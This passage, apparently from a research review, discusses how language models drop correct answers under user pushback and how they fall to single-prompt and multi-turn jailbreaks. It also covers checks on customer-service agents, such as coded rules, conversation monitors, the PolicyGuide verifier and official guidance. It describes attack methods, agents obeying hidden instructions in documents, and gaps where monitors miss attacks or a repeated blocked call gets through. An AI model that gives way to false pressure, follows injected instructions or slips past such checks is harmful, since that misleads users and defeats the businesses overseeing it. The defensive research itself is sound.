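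The nine reasoning models gave up about 20% of their right answers at some point, a smaller share than in the climate tests. The choice of models, the questions and the scoring may all have contributed to the difference. The fabricated evidence cannot explain it, because most of the climate answers that changed did so before the user offered any.

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven older models in a study published in *Scientific Reports*. They repeated false statements during a conversation, argued with the models and gave them a second chance to correct errors, according to University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which fits the idea that a model's least certain answers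 are the first to change.

The university ranks DeepSeek-R1 as the most persuadable model, but mostly because the researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic answers, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. But Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where sarcasm is less of a problem, and DeepSeek-R1 was still the second least stable of their nine models.

Some of the Arizona models went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, warned that a person relying on such a model for a decision would be relying on chance. An attacker who can end the conversation at will has an advantage over that person, because the attacker can stop when the model gives the desired answer. But extra turns also helped, since four of the seven models corrected their errors every time they had a second opportunity. The university's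 account gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how reliable that result is.

Li and colleagues challenged models with messages from a prepared list, in random order. The models still dropped right answers, so an attacker does not need to adapt to a model's replies to cause this. Getting a model to adopt one particular wrong answer may be harder.

Ping and colleagues' medical trials compared pushback with false claims made in the first message, which neither the climate nor the reasoning-model experiment did. False claims made without invented sources succeeded more than four times as often when they challenged an answer the model had already given. This may be because an objection suggests that the model made a mistake, while a belief stated at the start is only one more thing for the model to consider.

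### Jailbreaks in one message and in several

Researchers have compared single prompts with multi-turn conversations more often for jailbreaks than for wrong predictions. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested attacks in both formats. The single-prompt versions succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn versions 24.1%.

The average difference between the two formats is small, but it varies widely between models. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single prompt. Of those that worked on GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single prompt and none worked only over several turns. Testing Claude 3 Opus only with single prompts, or GPT-3.5 only with conversations, would have missed many weaknesses. Both models are long out of date, so the result is useful mainly as a reason to test both formats.

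*MultiBreak* (2026) found a clearer lead for conversations, which grew with the number of turns. It measured success on the first attempt and used the same harmful goals for both formats. However, it grouped dialogues by the number of turns needed for a successful jailbreak. A goal may be in the six-turn group because shorter attacks on it had failed, in which case a single prompt would probably fail too. The gap would then widen with length even if extra turns did not make an attack more effective. The single prompts also came from one automatic generator, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

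### The same number of attempts

To compare single-prompt and multi-turn attacks fairly, researchers have to decide whether to count attempts by conversation or by message. If they count by message, a six-turn conversation should be compared with six separate prompts rather than with a single prompt.

This choice matters a lot in the 2024 figures. A single prompt succeeded in 21% of attempts and a multi-turn conversation in 24.1%. To close that gap, a second single prompt would have to work in only about 4% of the cases where the first failed. If the two tries were independent, single prompts would reach 37.6%. Tries at the same request are rarely independent, as the airline experiments showed, but even a small amount of chance variation between them would be enough to close the gap.

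*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published multi-turn methods on 159 harmful requests. The original studies had allowed different numbers of turns, retries and fresh starts. When the researchers set the same limits for every method, some methods lost much of their advantage and the ranking changed substantially. An attack success rate therefore depends partly on how many turns and attempts the attacker was allowed.

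The ranking also depended on which judge scored the replies. Jailbreak studies commonly use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful enough to count. Different judges gave substantially different success rates for the same replies because they scored partial answers differently. A difference of a few points between studies with different judges is therefore weak evidence that one attack works better than another.

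Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of the attacks at a time. How a method generated its messages mattered most. Revising a message after it failed, and deciding when to retry or start over, helped moderately. Sampling repeatedly from a fixed strategy could work as well as inventing elaborate new ones. So adaptation seems to help somewhat, but part of the apparent skill in a multi-turn attack comes from repeated attempts.

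The study compared the five methods only with one another, so it does not show whether conversations would beat single prompts under equal limits. *MultiBreak* equalises the number of attempts but not the number of messages. On this evidence, multi-turn jailbreaks do have an advantage on some models, but we don't know how much of it would remain if the single-prompt attacker could send as many messages.

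The right limit depends on the system under attack. Counting messages makes sense for an anonymous chatbot, where an attacker can start a new chat with almost no effort. Counting conversations is more realistic for a bank that records failed attempts, and an attacker there might prefer one long call to several short ones.

### Harmless messages and compressed attacks

A request spread over several turns can get past a filter that checks one message at a time. In the banking tests, for instance, an ordinary transfer became suspicious because of something the customer had said earlier. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) examined whether language models' internal states reflect the danger as such conversations develop.

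They recorded the internal activity of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters during harmful and harmless conversations, then looked for a direction in that activity that separated the two. They measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The separation was strongest when the model had the full conversation and generally weaker when it had only the latest message. It also grew as the attacks progressed. The purpose was therefore clearer from the whole conversation than from individual messages. The signal for harmfulness was only weakly related to the one associated with refusing, so a small model may represent a conversation as harmful and still comply. Husieva and Alvarez did not test whether changing either signal would change the reply,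 so their evidence is only correlational.

The researchers also copied each conversation into a single user message. This generally made harmful and harmless cases harder to tell apart, which suggests that the division into turns carries information of its own. They discuss earlier work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which found that compressed and full versions produced similar internal activity but covered only five handmade attacks on one model.

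They also cite a study by Ha and colleagues that compressed multi-turn attacks into single prompts. If a compressed attack still works, the model did not need to produce the earlier replies itself, and the content of the conversation mattered more than its form. The idea that models build on their own answers then explains less of the attack's success. It may still explain some, because a compressed message can quote the model's earlier replies, and the model might treat a quotation almost as its own statement.

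An attack compressed into one message no longer depends on the model's replies, but someone may have needed those replies to discover what worked. In the notation used earlier, the strategy A has produced a fixed input x. That input may fail on the next case, and a filter has a better chance of detecting the attack's purpose when it is all in one message.

### Whether refusals weaken over time

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a small pilot test of whether persistence makes a model's refusals less firm as a conversation continues. A language model trained to attack other models pursued five harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each pairing of goal and model. Three judges scored every reply on a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance.

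Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Three succeeded in the first round, before the attacker had seen any reply, so they were in effect single-prompt attacks. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused a request in the first round but complied in the second, after the attacker presented it differently. This is the only conversation in the pilot where adapting clearly helped the attacker.

The other 11 conversations each went on for eight more rounds without a success. Their scores varied at first and then settled at or near outright refusal by rounds six to ten, which suggests that refusals became firmer.

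Fifteen conversations are far too few for a reliable rate, and the 95% confidence interval for the 26.7% figure runs from about 8% to 55%. The attacker may also have been poor at long conversations. It was trained on single prompts, and during development similar attackers had tended to drift from their goal as a conversation went on. In three rounds, all against Gemini, it refused to attack. Some of the models' apparent resistance may therefore be due to a weak attacker. Requests that reach a second round are also likely to be the ones the model refuses most firmly.

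A user can also use extra turns to ask for something acceptable first, rather than to repeat a refused request, so that the conversation contains no refusal when the forbidden request arrives. Hashemi Rad and colleagues' shop agents failed more often when the customer had first asked for something legitimate and unrelated. This is compatible with models being more likely to keep refusing once they have refused, because these agents had not yet refused anything.

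### From refusals to wrong predictions

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. If a user asks for malicious code ten times, the tenth refusal is as correct as the first, so it does little harm if the model becomes harder to sway. But a prediction should change when the evidence does, and a medical system that became harder to sway with every message might ignore a new test result. The hardening in Owiredu-Ashley's pilot is therefore poor evidence of how reliable a diagnosis or a refund decision would be over many turns, and training a model to imitate it could do harm.

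Success is easier to measure for predictions than for jailbreaks. Two judges can disagree about whether a partly useful reply counts as a jailbreak, but an exam question has an answer key, and a program can compare an airline's database with its correct final state. This removes one of the problems that Zhang and colleagues found, but only in tests. A deployed system usually doesn't have the answer key, although it may be able to check some of the facts the answer depends on.

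Ordinary errors are also a bigger problem for studies of wrong predictions than for jailbreak studies. A model seldom writes working malicious code by accident, so a jailbreak study can attribute most successes to the attacker. But models often misdiagnose a patient or misapply a baggage rule when nobody is trying to mislead them, so a study of wrong predictions needs controls for both the single message and the conversation before it can do the same.

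The warnings about counting attempts apply to both. Some models will probably be weaker against conversations and others against single messages, but a company can't tell from the jailbreak results which of its own models are which.

Detection of harmful intent applies least to everyday lies. Husieva and Alvarez could look for a signal of harmful intent because their attacks were about harmful subjects, but a false claim to have travel insurance contains nothing harmful to detect. A consistent liar can also put the whole claim into the first message.

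## Checks that protect the decision

Training a model against an attacker and reminding it of the policy both helped in earlier experiments, but the model still made the decision, and users could still mislead it. Developers can also put checks around the decision so that misleading the model has less effect.

An invented refund request shows what each kind of check can do. A customer bought a glass lamp for $120 and received it 45 days ago. The shop refunds unwanted goods within 30 days and goods that arrived damaged within 60. The customer first writes that she doesn't like the lamp, and learns that she is too late. She then writes that it arrived cracked, that it cost $180, that another agent has already approved the refund, and that she wants the refund sent to a new card.

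### Facts in the backend's own records

The order record contains the price, the delivery date and the original card, and the support log shows whether anyone approved a refund. If the system takes these facts from its records, it relies on the customer's word only for the crack.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang and colleagues, August 2026) applies this principle by accepting each fact about eligibility only when a tool result confirms it. It still takes the customer's choices and consent from the chat, because her own words are the best evidence of what she wants.

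They also sorted the 28 requirements in tau²-bench's retail policy by the evidence each one needs. Fourteen need only a look-up, 13 need only the conversation, and one needs both. Most of the 13 concern the agent's own conduct or the customer's agreement, such as getting an explicit yes before changing an order. Only one, the reason for cancelling an order, depends on a private fact about the customer. Records can therefore settle most questions of eligibility in a shop. This is harder in medicine, as Utah's pilot showed with side effects and new illnesses.

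A record check only works if the agent does it, and GPT-5.4 often skipped it in the airline tests, so software has to require the look-up. The check can also wrong an honest customer if the record is mistaken. For example, a courier may have marked a stolen parcel as delivered, so the shop needs to let customers dispute the record.

### Rules enforced in code before an action runs

A model can have the right record in front of it and still pay the wrong amount. Ordinary code can prevent this by inspecting each tool call before it runs. Let a be the proposed refund, c the card that would receive it and d the number of days since delivery. The code lets the payment through only if

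a ≤ 120, c = the original card, and d ≤ 60.

The customer can't get $180 or use the new card, even if she has fully convinced the model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* includes a similar rule about the original payment method. To enforce it, the software has to save the result of an earlier look-up and compare it with a later call.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how much such rules help. Its program uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, checks the rules for faults, and then applies them without any model. In tests on tau²-bench with a 26-billion-parameter agent, the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop tasks. The 66.3% figure is based on a strict reading of the rule about customer confirmation, and drops to 36.8% on a looser reading.

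The counts behind the airline percentages suggest that the rules removed mostly bad calls. Without the rules, the agent made 119 calls that complied with the policy and 234 that did not. With the rules, it made 113 that complied and 3 that did not. But the simulated customers were not running planned attacks, so the result shows that code corrects an agent's mistakes and is weaker evidence of how well code withstands a determined liar.

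Writing the rules is the difficult part. One draft turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate the user. Only 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of 53 for the shop passed the checks. During development, one rule would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in conversations that had ended correctly without it.

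Other teams had similar trouble. *Soteria* (2026) reports that formalising each policy took only a few hours, but the researchers later had to correct some rules and add missing ones. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses 45 rules to cover the parts of three customer-service policies that tools can enforce, but two of those rules are stricter than the policy they came from. As *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "determinism is not the same as correctness", since a faulty rule gives the same wrong answer every time.

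Those faults hurt honest customers. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a set of coded checks, on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4. In a single try, the checks raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent handled correctly from 86.5% to 96.9%, but the share of permitted changes that the agent completed fell from 43.3% to 21.2%.

Even a sound rule can block a legitimate request. Yu and colleagues also tested their program on a simulated bank whose agent reads documents with hidden instructions. One rule let the agent pay only people whom the user had named or paid before. No money went to the attacker's account in 288 tests. But the rule also stopped a user from paying a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill. In eight tests, the agent followed hidden instructions to pay someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

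In the lamp example, the code can check everything except the reason for the refund. If the model enters "arrived damaged", the refund falls within the 60-day limit and goes through.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

The customer gave one reason for returning the lamp, heard that it did not qualify, and then gave another. That change appears only in the chat, so a check on the order record or the final tool call will miss it. A monitor that reads the whole conversation could detect the change and trigger a request for evidence. *Conf-Guard* (2026) reports that most classifiers judge one turn at a time and can't use the history.

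Most published results for such monitors concern jailbreaks. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested a monitor that missed 54 of 588 attacks (9.2%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). Many of the false alarms came from role-play and creative writing that matched the monitor's list of suspicious phrases.

Even with a false alarm rate of 1.2%, most of the monitor's alarms could be false in a real shop, because attacks may be much rarer there than in the test, where they made up 5.5% of conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 conversations, the monitor would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 1,200 honest customers, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a request for a photograph, but if it ends the chat, the shop turns away about 13 honest customers for every attacker it stops.

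The same monitor flagged none of 60 conversations that contained a single injected instruction among harmless turns. The paper counts these as correct results, because one odd phrase should not block a user. But an attacker may need only one message, as the Instagram takeovers showed.

False alarms also depend on where the developer sets the threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set each detector to catch 90% of the attacks in a validation set, then ran it on about 1,000 ordinary chats. One detector flagged 11.6% of the chats with a threshold from one version of the validation set and 20.0% with a threshold from another. A second detector flagged none, but it had flagged all 120 harmless chats in an earlier sample, when its threshold came from a different dataset.

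Ordinary chats may also be too easy a test. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that they rarely resemble attacks, so it adds harmless conversations that grow more complex or change topic, as attacks often do. A refund monitor would need a similar test with honest customers who change their story. For example, a customer may first say that she dislikes a lamp, and mention that it is cracked only when she learns that the crack matters for a refund.

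### How PolicyGuide follows a whole request

A customer service monitor can compare the conversation with the company's procedure, which gives it more evidence than suspicious phrases alone. PolicyGuard, which Kang and colleagues described in June 2026, does this when the agent proposes to change a record. A second language model reads the dialogue, and if a requirement is missing, the software removes the call that would make the change and sends the agent instructions for what to do instead.

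PolicyGuide starts before deployment, when a language model converts the written policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, looking up the order, choosing between two branches and authorising a change. Each step has a condition for completing it. The researchers checked the finished graphs against the policies by hand.

Before the agent answers each user message, a second language model, the verifier, reads the conversation, the tool results and the graph. It finds the customer's current place in the procedure, moves forward through every completed step, and stops at the first incomplete one. The agent then receives an instruction about that step. Ordinary software stores the position, so the agent does not have to remember it. In the lamp case, a graph might have a step for evidence of damage, and the request would stay there until a photograph arrived.

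Kang and colleagues tested the system on 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four tries:

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | Requirements with a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% | 2 of 43 |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% | 1 of 28 |
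| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% | 27 of 50 |

The large gain came in telecom, where the agent has to diagnose a fault, guide the customer through a repair and then check the result. Many of these steps change no company record, so a guard triggered only by such changes cannot intervene in them. The retail gain and PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard on the airline tasks are both within the noise.

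The graph and the verifier worked best together. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the unguided agent completed 25.0% of them in all four tries. Giving the agent the graph without a verifier raised this to 32.5%, and giving the verifier the plain policy instead of the graph raised it to 35.0%. The full system reached 67.5%. The airline graph, which GPT-5.4 had written, also helped agents running on other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 48.0% to 68.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72.0% to 78.0%, the same as with PolicyGuard.

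PolicyGuide helped honest airline customers more than PolicyGuard did, but was slightly less strict. With GPT-5.4, PolicyGuide raised the share of permitted changes completed in all four tries from 19.2% to 34.6%, while PolicyGuard left it at 19.2%. On requests that the agent should refuse, PolicyGuard scored 100% and PolicyGuide 91.7%. PolicyGuide did better against the IBM attacker, but only by three conversations out of 80, which is too few to say which guard is safer. Kang and colleagues ran the attack only on the airline, so we don't know how well the telecom graph works against a lying customer.

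The system has two known gaps. If the agent attempts an unauthorised change, the software removes the call and consults the verifier again, but only once per user message, so an agent that ignored the advice and immediately repeated the call would get the change through. If the verifier fails with an error, the conversation continues without it. Coded rules could close both gaps for requirements that code can express.

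Customers also wait longer. With a simulated customer who replied at once, the average retail conversation took 194 seconds instead of 35. The verifier cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per conversation. In an audit of 18 failures, ten occurred because the verifier transferred the customer to a person too soon, and the other eight involved a transfer that the agent should have made but didn't.

### A fresh judgement without the user's arguments

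PolicyGuide's verifier reads everything the user writes, so repeated pressure from a user might affect its judgement as well as the agent's. A fourth kind of check gives a second model or a person only the evidence. For the lamp, this would be the policy, the order record, any photograph, and a neutral statement that the customer reports a crack. The second judge does not receive her complaints, her claim about an earlier approval, or the first model's replies. If the two judgements differ, the system holds the payment.

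Measurements of this design are hard to find, but the medical experiments suggest it could either help or hurt accuracy. GPT-5-mini became less accurate when clinicians unanimously backed a wrong disease, and a second judge that wasn't given their opinions should avoid that loss. But GPT-5-mini became more accurate when most of the clinicians were right, and the second judge would miss that improvement.

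Separating evidence from argument takes judgement because the same statement can be both. If the customer says that the lamp was a gift and stayed in its box for a month, she is arguing for the refund but also giving evidence about when she could have found the crack. Someone has to decide whether to pass that on to the second judge. If the first model writes the summary, it may present a claim it wrongly accepted as a fact, as happened when the false opioid dose reached Doctronic's medical note.

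The second judge may also make the same mistakes as the first. The chance that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong).

If two judge models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1%. If the second is wrong in 60% of the cases that the first gets wrong, both are wrong in 6%. In its classification of attacks, NIST (2025) warns that models used to detect harmful exchanges may fail together with the models they monitor. A second judge from another developer might share fewer weaknesses with the first, although the two can still have learned the same errors.

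This check protects against pressure much better than against lies. The neutral line about the crack still repeats the customer's claim, and a second judge that treats the claim as true will approve the refund.

### What official guidance recommends

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterparts advise companies to limit what a model can do, because they do not expect anyone to make the model fully reliable. In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting on their behalf. Databases have a reliable defence against SQL injection, but he thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

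He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit its actions. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The lamp's buyer can't approve her own refund, so by this rule the model reading her messages shouldn't be able to approve it alone. He is wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword a message. He suggests logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. He writes that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

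NIST similarly describes designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. David C's post and this part of NIST's document are about injected instructions, and a lie about a lamp contains none. But a cap on refunds limits the payment whether an instruction or a lie led the model to propose it.

Advice on agents is newer and less settled. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies including the NCSC, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Renewing prescriptions and moving money between bank accounts do not seem to meet that standard. The guidance also recommends having a second agent check new tasks against policy, and having agents stop by default and refer the case to a person when they are uncertain.

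In August 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, the NCSC published interim advice not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. The NCSC is still preparing its formal guidance, and NIST is still preparing detailed security controls for language-model assistants and agents, which it renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October. A preliminary draft of NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) mentions customer-service chat and the need to secure AI systems against adversarial inputs, but only in general terms.

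### Facts that only the user knows

After all four checks, the shop still has to decide whether to believe that the lamp arrived cracked. A doctor faces the same problem with a patient who reports pain, and a bank with a customer who explains why he is sending money abroad. No record can confirm these statements, and many people who make them are telling the truth.

A shop can compare the cost of reviewing a damage claim with the average loss from paying it unchecked. Let q be the probability that a claim is true. Paying claims for a $120 lamp without a check loses an average of (1 − q) × $120 per claim. If 95% of the claims are true, that is $6, and a $10 review isn't worth it. For a $2,000 television the average loss is $100, so the review is worthwhile if it catches most false claims. If word spreads that the claim always works, and only 60% of claims are then true, the average loss on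 the lamp rises to $48. The shop can't tell from its records whether a particular claim is true, but it can count how many claims each account has made.

In medicine, rejecting a true claim can do as much harm as accepting a false one, and both harms are hard to quantify. A system that can't tell whether a claim is true can abstain, ask for outside evidence or refer the case to a person.

Abstention is useful only if the system maintains it. In the medical experiments, even GPT-5.2 often gave up a correct abstention when the user merely suggested other diagnoses. Software could store the abstention and reopen the case only when new evidence arrives, much as PolicyGuide holds a request at a step until that step is complete. But a patient in pain needs treatment, so a medical system that abstains has to refer the patient elsewhere.

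Outside evidence helps to the extent that it is harder for a liar to supply than for an honest person. A photograph can show that the lamp has a crack but not when it cracked. Requiring the customer to return the lamp proves little more, but it prevents them from keeping both the lamp and the money. Each requirement also excludes some honest people, which is partly why Utah did not demand full health records.

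Referring a case to a person works best when that person can learn something the system could not. A doctor can't measure pain directly either, but can examine the patient, ask questions the chatbot missed and arrange a test. A reviewer who receives only the chatbot's notes relies on the same false statements as the system. Sending every doubtful case to a person lengthens the queue, which delays honest patients and leaves less time to examine each case.

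When doubt remains, the decision-maker can choose a smaller step or one that is easier to reverse. A doctor might prescribe a few days' supply and see the patient again, and a bank might hold an unusual transfer for a day while it contacts the customer. This reduces what a liar gains from each lie, but it also means that honest people have to wait or make a second visit.
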